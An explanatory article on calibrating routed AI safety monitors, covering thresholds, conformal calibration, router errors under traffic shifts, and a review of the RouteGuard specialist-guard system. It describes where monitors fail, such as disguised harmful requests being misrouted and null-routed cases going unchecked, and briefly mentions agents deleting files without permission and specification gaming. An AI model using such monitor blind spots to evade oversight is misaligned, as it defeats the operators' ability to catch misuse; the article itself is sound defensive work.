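# Keeping safety monitors calibrated across the case types they route between

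## Routed monitors and what it means to calibrate them

A safety monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer) for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. Misuse is when a person tries to get harmful help, such as help attacking a computer network. Misbehaviour is when the AI system itself departs from its instructions, such as by deleting files the user wanted edited. The monitor raises an alarm if the score passes a set value, called the alarm threshold.

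The simplest monitors apply one score and one threshold to every case. A routed monitor first uses a router, which may be a fixed rule or a trained model, to assign each case to a type, such as coding requests or payment actions. It then applies the detector, threshold or score map (a function that turns raw scores into probabilities) that its developer fitted to that type. Cases that the router sends the same way form a route. Because the router makes mistakes, a case's route may not match its true type. The risks and error rates that a developer states for the monitor therefore depend on the router and the mix of traffic as well as on the detectors.

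### What an alarm does

*Misalignment monitoring*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes a monitor in current use. It checks whether an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, is interpreting its user's instructions properly in high-stakes actions: accessing or transferring sensitive data, or making destructive changes. The monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for a verdict and may complete an action before the monitor flags it. When the monitor identifies a possible problem, it can send the developer an alert. It can also stop the conversation, which returns an error to the developer's application but does not reverse completed actions. Some kinds of request produce alerts only, and the monitor does not cover requests through one of OpenAI's interfaces. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains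 that people who use the models directly can in some cases read the findings, compare them with what they wanted and let the agent continue.

OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review. The documentation gives no rate for either error. The standard measures are the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases that do.

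Both depend on what counts as one case. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that takes a safety signal from a second model, a verifier, at every step of an output. The first signal to cross the threshold raises the alarm, which can halt the output, bring in a stronger verifier or call a human reviewer. They count errors per whole output because one crossing anywhere is enough to raise the alarm. A long harmless output therefore has more chances to cause a false alarm than a short one.

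### Why sort cases at all

The same evidence can mean different things in different case types. Code that exploits a software flaw is ordinary in a security audit but alarming when the task is to tidy a spreadsheet. Case types also differ in how common misuse is and how much harm a missed case would do.

OpenAI treats at least two subjects separately, cybersecurity and biology. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity capability have additional automated safeguards, which can temporarily limit access once activity meets certain thresholds. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these safeguards and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes another automated check that some requests in the two fields go through before the user sees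 an answer.

Some evidence suggests that detectors do better when fitted to their material. Schirmer and colleagues ran their monitor on FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, with a verifier trained on that dataset, and its detection rate was close to 1. On red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, they used the general safety classifier Llama Guard, and the detection rate stayed below 0.8. The two tests differ in more than the verifier, so the comparison only weakly supports using specialized detectors.

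### Ranking, calibrated scores and controlled false alarms

Reports on monitors often give a single figure of merit, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It measures ranking. Take one harmful case and one harmless case at random: the AUROC is the probability that the harmful one has the higher score, with ties counting as half. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) writes it as

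$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r_i>r_j\}+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}\{r_i=r_j\}\Big]$$

where, for a monitor, $P$ is the set of harmful cases, $N$ the set of harmless ones and $r$ the score. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the scores enters the formula, so any strictly increasing rescaling leaves the AUROC where it was.

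A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency. For example, about 20% of the cases with a calibrated score of 0.2 are real misbehaviour. A controlled false alarm rate is a separate property, since it concerns only the threshold and the harmless cases.

A monitor can have the first property without the other two. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 90 are harmless and score 0.6, and 10 are harmful and score 0.9. Every harmful case outranks every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. But the scores are not calibrated, because 60% of the cases that score 0.6 should be harmful and none are. A developer who reads the scores as probabilities and sets the alarm threshold at 0.5 will stop all 90 harmless cases, a false alarm rate of 100%. A threshold of 0.7 would separate the two groups perfectly, but the developer can't find it from the AUROC.

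Moving the threshold does not always help. If 5% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 95% score below every harmful case, the AUROC is 0.95, which looks strong. But any threshold that keeps the false alarm rate under 5% catches no harmful cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which agent monitors ranked cases well but did not give usable first alerts at low false alarm rates.

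The other properties can also occur alone. A monitor that gives every case the same score, equal to the overall rate of harm, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. A monitor that raises an alarm on a random 5% of cases has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, but its detection rate is also 5%. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false statements by language models, includes a result close to the first example. The best-calibrated method had an expected calibration error (the average gap between score and observed frequency) of 0.083 and an AUROC of 0.527, while a poorly calibrated method had the second-highest AUROC, 0.638.

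Training normally produces uncalibrated scores. Harmful cases are rare, so developers often give them extra weight, which shifts the scale of the scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) studies small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals. Because of this shift, it reports only how well the classifiers rank cases and treats calibration as a separate stage that a developer would have to add and validate.

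### Calibration within groups

A score can be calibrated overall and wrong for every type of case inside the total. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to deal with this. Their concern was fairness in decisions about people, such as loans, but the definition carries over to monitors unchanged. Let $x_i$ be the score of case $i$ and $p_i^*$ its true probability of harm. For a group $S$, let $S_v$ be the cases with score $v$. The score is $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ if there is a subset $S'$ holding at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the group such that

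$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim S_v\cap S'}\,[x_i-p_i^*]\,\Big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } v.$$

In words, among cases in the group with the same score, the average true risk is within $\alpha$ of that score, after setting aside a small part of the group. The score is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on a collection of groups $\mathcal{C}$ if this holds for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$. The groups may overlap, and if one of them is the whole population, the score is also calibrated overall.

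Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate what the stronger condition adds with a group in which the event is certain for half the members and impossible for the rest. A score of 1/2 for everyone is calibrated on the whole group but useless within each half. If the collection also contains the half where the event is certain, that score no longer meets the condition.

Multicalibration does not equalise false alarm rates across case types. The invented numbers below describe two types with 1,000 cases each. Every score is either 0.1 or 0.6, the scores are exactly calibrated within both types, and the alarm threshold is 0.5.

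| Case type | Score 0.1 | Score 0.6 | Harmless cases | False alarms | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 900 | 100 | 850 | 40 | 4.7% | 40% |
| Payment actions | 500 | 500 | 650 | 200 | 31% | 86% |

Misuse is more common among the payment actions, so more harmless payments get the same high scores as harmful ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues recount earlier work proving that, outside degenerate cases, scores cannot be calibrated within groups and also have balanced errors across groups. A developer who wants a particular false alarm rate in each type has to set thresholds to achieve it.

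### Setting a threshold from ranked scores

The usual method is conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from the ranks of held-out scores and assumes nothing about their distribution. Suppose a developer has 99 cases that reviewers judged harmless and that were not used to train the detector. The developer scores them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the alarm to sound above the 95th. If nothing distinguishes a new harmless case from these 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined set. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. Tied scores can only lower this chance. In general, for a target rate $\varepsilon$ and $n$ harmless scores, the threshold is the $\lceil(1-\varepsilon)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score.

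The assumption that nothing sets the new case apart is called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Calibration cases from spring and new cases from autumn may not be, if users or models have changed in between.

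The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With independent draws, about 44% of sets of 99 harmless scores would produce a threshold with a true false alarm rate above 5%, usually by a couple of points. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare this kind of control with a stricter one, which bounds the rate for all but a chosen small fraction of calibration sets. By direct calculation, 95% confidence with the same 99 scores requires raising the threshold from the 95th smallest score to the 98th, and with fewer than 59 scores, no observed score is high enough to be the threshold.

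Calibration doesn't depend on the detector being good. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a language model's solutions to math problems with two signals, a dedicated verifier and the model's own token probabilities. At a false alarm target of about 30%, the verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught about half.

### Pooled and per-type guarantees

A threshold set on mixed traffic comes with a pooled guarantee, which bounds the average error over all cases. If payment actions make up a tenth of harmless traffic, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 41% on payments and 1% on everything else exactly meets a pooled target of 5%. For a type with share $\delta$, a pooled bound of $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that the error rate is at most $\varepsilon/\delta$, which is 50% here. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*,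 warn that such differences between subpopulations can matter a great deal in high-stakes decisions. A guarantee for each individual input would be ideal, but they cite proofs that no method can provide one exactly from finite data without further assumptions. A guarantee for each case type is a workable middle ground between a pooled guarantee and one for each input.

Mondrian conformal calibration, which Gibbs and colleagues credit to Vovk and co-authors in 2003, gives a per-type guarantee, meaning a bound that holds separately within each type. The developer divides the cases into non-overlapping groups and repeats the ranking recipe in each, so that a new harmless payment is ranked only against earlier harmless payments. The same argument about ranks proves the bound and requires exchangeability only within each group, as *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) shows.

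Calibrating each group separately requires enough data in every group. Angelopoulos and colleagues put the minimum at roughly $1/\varepsilon$ cases per group, which is 19 harmless cases of each type for a 5% target and 999 for a 0.1% target. Below the minimum, the only threshold that satisfies the bound is one that never raises an alarm. Small groups also limit how finely the rate can be adjusted. With 32 cases, the size of the smallest group in the survey study, the achievable rates are about three percentage points apart.

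Case types can also overlap. An agent that writes code to issue refunds belongs to two types, and it is unclear which threshold should apply. Splitting overlapping groups into smaller, separate ones would remove the overlap, but Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023) observe in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* that the guarantee weakens as the groups shrink.

### Wrong routes, mix shifts and within-type shifts

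Even careful per-type calibration can fail in operation if the router sends cases to the wrong route. The Mondrian bound applies to the groups that the sorting rule defines. If the developer sorts the calibration cases with the deployed router, the bound holds for each route, but it gives little assurance about true payments cases when the "payments" route also contains some coding requests. If the developer sorts the calibration cases by their true types but the router sorts new ones, the bound can fail for the routes as well. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles groups that depend on unobserved attributes by letting a case belong fractionally to several groups.

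A mix shift is a change in how common each type is, while the cases within each type stay the same. In the example with rates of 1% and 41%, the pooled false alarm rate rises from 5% to 13% when payments grow from 10% to 30% of harmless traffic. Thresholds fitted to the true types keep their per-type rates when the mix shifts. With an imperfect router, the rates may change, because the mix of types inside each route changes too.

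In a within-type shift, the scores or the harm rates change inside one type. For example, an update to the monitored agent might raise the scores of its harmless payment actions, so the old threshold stops more of them, however accurate the router is. If instead only the odds of misuse double, and harmful and harmless payments keep their usual scores, the false alarm rate doesn't change, but payments with a score of 0.2 are now harmful a third of the time.

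## A worked example: two case types, an imperfect router, changing traffic

Suppose a company monitors two types of case, coding requests and ordinary chat, and coding makes up 20% of the traffic. The router sends 90% of coding cases to the coding route, along with 5% of chat cases by mistake. All other cases go to the chat route. The detector gives each case a high or a low score. Among high-scoring cases, 40% of coding cases and 5% of chat cases are harmful. To be calibrated, the monitor has to assign the right probability of harm to a high score on each route.

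### The harm rate on a route

Each route contains cases of both types, so its harm rate is the average of the two types' harm rates, weighted by each type's share of the route. To find the weights, let $\pi_t$ be the share of traffic that belongs to type $t$, $s_t$ the share of that type's cases that score high, and $a_{tr}$ the probability that the router sends a case of type $t$ to route $r$. High-scoring cases of type $t$ on route $r$ then make up $\pi_t s_t a_{tr}$ of all traffic. If a share $h_t$ of the type's high-scoring cases is harmful, the harm rate among high-scoring cases on the route is

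$$H_r=\frac{\sum_t \pi_t\,s_t\,a_{tr}\,h_t}{\sum_t \pi_t\,s_t\,a_{tr}}.$$

The formula assumes that every case belongs to exactly one type and that, within a type, the router's mistakes are independent of the score and of whether the case is harmful. The example also assumes that high scores are equally common in both types, so $s_t$ cancels, and that all figures are true rates without sampling error. When traffic changes in the example, only the shares $\pi_t$ change, while the harm rates, the score rates and the router's error rates stay fixed.

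By definition, a mix shift changes only the proportions of the case types, so the router's error rates within each type stay constant. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) makes this point about fixed classifiers in general. In practice, the assumption that only the proportions change can fail. For example, new coding users may phrase their requests differently from the old ones.

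### Two ways to fit the score map

At the original mix, 1,000 high-scoring cases consist of 200 coding cases and 800 chat cases. The coding route receives 180 coding cases, 72 of them harmful, and 40 chat cases, 2 of them harmful. Its harm rate is 74 out of 220, or 33.6%. The chat route receives the other 20 coding cases, 8 of them harmful, and the other 760 chat cases, 38 of them harmful. Its harm rate is 46 out of 780, or 5.9%.

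A developer could fit the score map on cases whose true type is known, such as a labelled collection of coding tasks. The map would assign 40% to a high score on the coding route, overstating the risk by more than six percentage points. Or the developer could run the deployed router on a sample of real traffic, have reviewers label the results, and fit one map per route. The coding route's map would assign the same score 33.6%, which is correct for this traffic.

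The router in this example is 94% accurate, yet harm rates differ by only 28 points between the routes, compared with 35 points between the case types. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found the same effect in audits that infer people's race from their names and addresses. A price difference measured between inferred groups is a mixture of the true group effects, with weights that depend on how often each group receives each label. Measured differences can therefore be too small even when most labels are correct.

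The result also depends on the simplifying assumption that high scores are equally common in coding and chat. If they were four times as common in coding, coding would make up half of all high-scoring cases instead of a fifth, and the chat route's harm rate would be 8.3%. The result depends on the mix of case types among high-scoring cases, which can differ a lot from the mix in total traffic.

### When the mix changes

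The table applies the formula to three mixes. Nothing changes from row to row except the share of coding.

| Coding share of traffic | Share of traffic on the coding route | Share of that route that is really coding | Harm rate, coding route | Harm rate, chat route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 49% | 22.0% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 22% | 82% | 33.6% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 56% | 96% | 38.8% | 9.8% |

The map fitted on routed cases is right only for the traffic mix in the calibration sample. When coding falls to 5% of traffic, the 5% of chat cases that are misrouted outnumber the coding cases on the coding route. The map still gives 33.6% for that route, but the true rate is 22.0%. When coding rises to 60%, the larger relative error is on the chat route, where the map gives 5.9% and the true rate is 9.8%. This error is more dangerous because the monitor now understates the risk on the route its operators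 worry about least. At this mix, the map fitted on true types is more accurate on the coding route, giving 40% when the true rate is 38.8%.

Medical screening has the same problem. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* gives the example of a test that correctly classifies 80% of people with a condition and 80% of people without it. If 5% of those tested have the condition, 17.4% of positive results are correct. If 20% have it, 50% are. The router is in effect a test for coding, so the share of its "coding" labels that are correct also depends on how much of the traffic is coding.

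Real traffic does shift this much. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of language models. Programming grew from roughly 11% of tokens (the units of text that models process) in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so 50% of tokens would correspond to only about 20–25% of requests. These shares also come from an imperfect router, a classifier that sorted a sample of about 0.25% of prompts using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Consistent tags became available only in May 2025.

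Some shifts are much faster. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of Claude rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. Anthropic's March report found that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations on its chat site. The trade publication PPC Land attributed this partly to the later sample overlapping with winter breaks. A calibration sample from a few weekdays in term time would not match the mix of conversations on a holiday weekend.

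### The same shifts with a perfect router

With a perfect router, each route contains a single case type, so the traffic shares cancel from the formula and the harm rates stay at 40% on the coding route and 5% on the chat route at all three mixes. In *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) similarly point out that an error guarantee that holds within every group also holds for any mixture of the groups. In this example, a map fitted on routed cases therefore becomes miscalibrated only if the router makes errors and the mix also changes.

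When coding falls from 20% to 5% of traffic, the harm rate among all high-scoring cases drops from 12% to 6.75% because the mix of cases has changed. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) distinguishes a mix shift, which it calls subpopulation shift, from a label shift, where the share of harmful cases changes but harmful cases as a whole look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. A developer who mistook this for a label shift and scaled down the odds of harm everywhere would lower the estimate for coding from 40% to 26%, even though it should still be 40%.

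How a developer selects calibration cases matters for a similar reason. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) analyses the best possible predictor for a selected sample. This predictor can remain calibrated within each group of the full population if selection depends on group membership, but may not if selection depends on the outcome. A developer with reliable type labels can therefore oversample a rare case type, but oversampling known misuse would inflate every harm rate unless the developer corrected for it.

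### Router errors tied to harm

The example so far assumes that the router misplaces harmful and harmless coding cases equally often. This is doubtful for a safety monitor, since people who want harmful help have a reason to disguise their requests. Suppose instead that among high-scoring coding cases, the router misplaces 20% of the harmful ones and 3.3% of the harmless ones. Since 40% of these cases are harmful, the router still misplaces 10% of them, and its accuracy remains 94%.

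At the original mix, the chat route again receives 20 high-scoring coding cases out of 1,000, but now 16 of them are harmful instead of 8. The chat route's harm rate rises from 5.9% to 6.9%, and the coding route's falls from 33.6% to 30.0%. If coding then grows to 60% of traffic, the chat route's harm rate reaches 15.2%, compared with 9.8% when errors were unrelated to harm. So a developer cannot calculate a route's harm rate from the types' harm rates and the router's accuracy, even if they also know the router's error rate for each type.

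The direction reverses if the router misplaces 2.5% of harmful and 15% of harmless coding cases, again 10% in total. The chat route's rate is then 5.1% and the coding route's is 36.4%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* draws the same distinction for medical data. Classification errors that are equally likely in sick and healthy people usually make a difference between groups look smaller, while errors that depend on who is sick have a less predictable effect.

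They can even make the difference look larger than it is. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give an example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. In the example, 70% of group A and 30% of group B live in the rich neighbourhood, so those are the groups' true approval rates. An auditor who assumes that everyone in the rich neighbourhood belongs to group A and everyone in the poor one to group B would measure 100% and 0%. Similarly, a router that sorts by a feature closely linked to harm could make one case type look far more dangerous than it is and another far safer. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, derive limits on how large such errors can be.

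### False alarms under one shared threshold

As with the payment actions earlier, a change in the traffic mix changes the overall false alarm rate even without a router. Suppose one shared threshold gives a false alarm rate of 0.5% in chat and 5% in coding. If harmless traffic is 80% chat and 20% coding, the overall false alarm rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%. If harmless traffic is split evenly, the rate is 2.75%, almost twice as high. This assumes that the threshold and both per-type rates stay fixed.

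*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves that, with two groups, the overall rate changes by the change in share times the gap between the groups' rates. Here the share changes by 30 percentage points and the gap is 4.5 points, so the overall rate changes by 1.35 points. With more than two groups, the overall rate can change by at most the total share moved times the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

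Measured gaps can be far wider than 4.5 points. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. At its default threshold, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from one agent benchmark and 66.9% from another. If an agent read only web pages and tool outputs like those in the first benchmark, and the share of tool outputs grew from 10% to 20%, the false alarm rate would rise from 3.5% to 6.4%. The same change would hardly matter for Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, which flagged 1.1% of ordinary text, none of the tool outputs from the first benchmark and 0.7% from the second.

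Monitors that read a model's activations can have similar gaps. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a test in which researchers set a probe's threshold on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. The monitored models refused only 4% of those prompts.

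False alarm rates broken down by route can be misleading. Suppose the company sorts its harmless cases with the imperfect router but keeps the shared threshold. When coding falls from 20% to 5% of harmless traffic, the false alarm rate on the coding route drops from 4.2% to 2.7% because misrouted chat makes up a larger share of that route. The detector is no more accurate on coding requests than before.

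### What unlabelled traffic can reveal

The company sees the route, the score and any alarm for every case. It learns a case's true type, and whether the case was harmful, only if someone reviews it.

The company can usually detect a mix shift without reviewing any cases. In the table, the coding route's share of traffic changes from 22% to either 9% or 56%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows that a statistical test on a classifier's outputs can detect this kind of shift. If the router's error rates are known and stable, the company can also estimate the true shares. It can see a rise in alarms too, but it cannot tell from the count alone whether misuse or harmless coding has increased.

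The cause of a change in route shares is harder to establish. The coding route would also receive 56% of traffic if coding cases stayed at 20% of traffic and the router began to send 47.5% of chat cases there, perhaps because chat users had started pasting in technical text. The harm rate on the coding route would then be 16%, not 38.8%. Reviewers could tell the two situations apart by checking the true type of a few dozen cases on that route, without judging whether any were harmful.

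Unlabelled traffic doesn't reveal some failures. In the example with errors tied to harm, the routes still receive 22% and 78% of high-scoring cases. A change in harm rates within a type can also be undetectable without labels. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes the extreme case, in which the inputs stay the same and every label flips. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that without assumptions about the shift, nobody can determine a classifier's accuracy on new data from unlabelled inputs.

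Methods that estimate performance without new labels therefore have to rely on an assumption, commonly that the probability of an outcome given the input stays the same (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). This may be reasonable if the input is the full text of a request and the text makes the case type clear. But if the company summarises each case by its score and route, the assumption is false in the example, because the harm rate for a high score on the coding route falls from 33.6% to 22.0%.

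The number of labels needed depends on the failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, the company would need about 120 labelled high-scoring cases from the coding route. To detect the rise from 5.9% to 6.9% on the chat route, it would need about 4,300. Checking directly whether routing errors are tied to harm takes less reviewing. Misplaced coding cases make up 2.6% of the high-scoring cases on the chat route, so reviewers would have to check the type of about 780 cases to find 20 of them. They would then judge harm only in those 20. That would almost always be enough to distinguish a harm rate of 80% among misplaced cases from the 40% expected if the errors were unrelated to harm.

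## RouteGuard: specialist guard models behind a learned router

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, replace the usual single guard with RouteGuard, a monitor made of five specialist guards and a router that decides which of them read each case. They argue that different harms need different decision rules. For example, an agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule of agent safety even if nothing in the text is harmful. A single model has to learn all the rules at once, and learning one can interfere with another.

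### The GuardZoo benchmark

Mo and colleagues built a benchmark, GuardZoo, from nine existing safety datasets. Its 32,460 samples include single prompts, conversations and records of agents at work. About half (16,423) are unsafe, and each unsafe sample has one or more of 15 category labels. About 35% of the unsafe samples have more than one.

Three language models from different companies first labelled every sample. Mo and colleagues kept the label for the 20,133 samples where all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. So 62% of the labels in the benchmark, which Mo and colleagues call human-annotated, rest on agreement between models. Any mistake that the three models share is still in the benchmark, and a guard that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

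### From router to verdict

The five specialists cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. Each is a copy of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on its own domain. It learns to name the violated categories in that domain, and to answer "none" for harmless cases and for cases whose only violations fall in other specialists' domains.

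The router is another fine-tuned Qwen3Guard. It outputs a list of zero or more domains. If the list is empty (the null route), no specialist runs and the system labels the case safe. Otherwise, the system takes the union of the categories that the chosen specialists flag and labels the case unsafe if there is at least one. The sizes in the names RouteGuard-0.6B, 4B and 8B refer to the router.

The published list assigns only 14 of the 15 categories to specialists. Terrorism and organized crime is missing, perhaps by oversight. If the list matches the actual assignment, the training rule sends a case whose only violation is terrorism to the null route, along with harmless cases.

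### Results

Mo and colleagues held out two of the nine sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and split the rest into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They report accuracy and F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. With $TP$ for harmful cases caught, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses,

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}.$$

Category F1 applies the same formula to the category labels, pooled over all truly unsafe cases. All figures in the table are percentages. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned the single guards on the same training data.

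| System | Accuracy, familiar sources | Unsafe F1 | Category F1 | Accuracy, held-out sources | Unsafe F1 | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.19 | 91.48 | 72.21 | 87.09 | 66.33 | 53.00 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 89.21 | 91.45 | 71.88 | 86.76 | 66.05 | 53.08 |
| Single guard, Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.17 | 91.38 | 71.27 | 83.13 | 46.43 | 34.59 |
| Single guard, Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.99 | 91.26 | 71.84 | 81.45 | 36.94 | 23.08 |
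| Single guard, ShieldGemma-9B | 88.58 | 90.88 | 71.09 | 83.88 | 65.64 | 44.25 |
| Single guard, Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.20 | 90.46 | 70.35 | 84.77 | 66.11 | 46.38 |
| Same specialists, graph router | 80.06 | 82.23 | 66.74 | 83.90 | 54.09 | 38.78 |
| Same specialists, contrastive router | 79.18 | 81.34 | 66.08 | 83.58 | 51.12 | 37.81 |
| Same specialists, small neural network | 78.45 | 80.39 | 65.00 | 83.36 | 50.99 | 37.79 |
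| Same specialists, nearest-neighbour router | 71.33 | 71.45 | 55.41 | 79.53 | 29.47 | 19.34 |

On familiar sources, RouteGuard-8B barely beats the best single guards. Its lead in accuracy over the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-4B amounts to one case out of about 5,160. Fine-tuning matters far more than routing, since Qwen3Guard-4B's accuracy was only 77% before fine-tuning. With the smallest router, RouteGuard's accuracy is 86.28%, below the 87.41% of a single guard of the same size, although RouteGuard's category F1 is slightly higher.

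The last four systems use RouteGuard's specialists and differ from it only in the router, so worse routing causes the drop from 89.19% to 71.33%. These figures measure the final verdict, not how often the router chose the right specialists.

The extra errors from bad routing were all missed harmful cases. RouteGuard-8B caught roughly 98% of harmful cases and raised false alarms on roughly 24% of harmless ones. With the nearest-neighbour router, those rates were about 61% and 14%. These rates are calculated from each system's accuracy and F1 and from the unsafe share of the test set, which the published figures put at about 59%.

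A false alarm rate of 24% would be hard to tolerate in ordinary traffic. If 1% of cases were harmful, only about one alarm in 25 would be correct. Real harm rates can be even lower. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a collection of real chats in which 0.14% involved hate or toxicity and 0.05% involved self-harm.

On the held-out sources, RouteGuard-8B's category F1 falls from 72 to 53. Category F1 excludes harmless cases, so the larger share of them in these sources can't explain the fall. Accuracy falls by only two points, but at least three quarters of the held-out cases are harmless, so a system that labeled everything safe would score 75% or more.

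RouteGuard still has the best accuracy and category F1 on these sources, but its unsafe F1 is almost the same as Llama Guard 3's. By the same arithmetic, RouteGuard-8B raised about 300 fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 3 over the 6,663 held-out cases but also caught about 140 fewer harmful cases. The router may have sent unfamiliar harmful cases to the null route, or the specialists may have missed them, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

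### Adding new domains

Mo and colleagues also simulated new threats arriving one domain at a time. At each step they trained a new specialist, left the existing ones unchanged and updated the router on a 20% sample from all domains. For comparison, they fine-tuned single guards on each new domain in turn. The single guards got worse at naming categories, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance.

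The comparison is tilted in RouteGuard's favour, because its router was retrained on old data at each step and the single guards apparently were not. A single guard retrained with the same 20% sample would be a fairer comparison. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having such a sample. Updating the router may also change which cases reach each specialist, even if the specialists stay the same, so a developer would have to recheck any threshold or score map fitted to the old routes.

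### How misses compound

The system catches a harmful case only if the router sends it to the right specialist and the specialist flags it. If the router sends 90% of harmful cases to the right specialist and the specialist catches 90% of those it receives, the system catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This calculation requires the specialist's catch rate on the cases it receives. If the specialist would instead catch 90% of all harmful cases in its domain, the total depends on how much the two models' misses overlap. It is 90% if the router misroutes exactly the cases the specialist would miss, and 80% if there is no overlap.

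The system may still flag an unsafe case when the router makes a mistake. If a case has violations in two domains and the router finds only one, the system can still reach the correct unsafe verdict, though it will miss a category. A specialist may also mistake another domain's violation for one of its own, but RouteGuard's training discourages this by teaching specialists to answer "none" outside their domains.

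In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how often such rescues happen. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to recognize insecure code. The resulting monitor missed only 0.3% of new examples of insecure code and caught 66% of harmful answers to ordinary questions. But it caught just 10% of coding cases with specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how its task is checked, down from 57% before fine-tuning.

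Suppose that in the 90% example, half of the misrouted cases reach a wrong specialist and the other half take the null route, where none are caught. If wrong specialists catch 10% of the cases they receive, the total rises from 81% to 81.5%. If they catch 66%, it rises to 84.3%.

Mistakes on the null route are also hard to detect. No specialist has scored the case, so there is no second verdict to compare and no specialist score to recheck against a lower threshold. A cascade that routes on a first detector's score at least keeps that score, and the router in *SafeRoute* (2025) only chooses between a small and a large general guard, so one of them always classifies the case. To find missed cases, RouteGuard's operators would have to review a random sample of null-routed traffic. If one in 1,000 null-routed cases were harmful, they would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding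 at least one.

Sending every case to all five specialists, and flagging it if any of them does, would remove the router's misses but cause more false alarms. If each specialist wrongly flagged 5% of harmless cases, independently of the others, together they would flag 23%.

### One general guard or several specialists

Mo and colleagues' best evidence for specialization comes from testing guards on one domain at a time, using F1 scores averaged over the categories in each domain.

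| Domain | Specialist, 0.6B | Single guard, 0.6B | Single guard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
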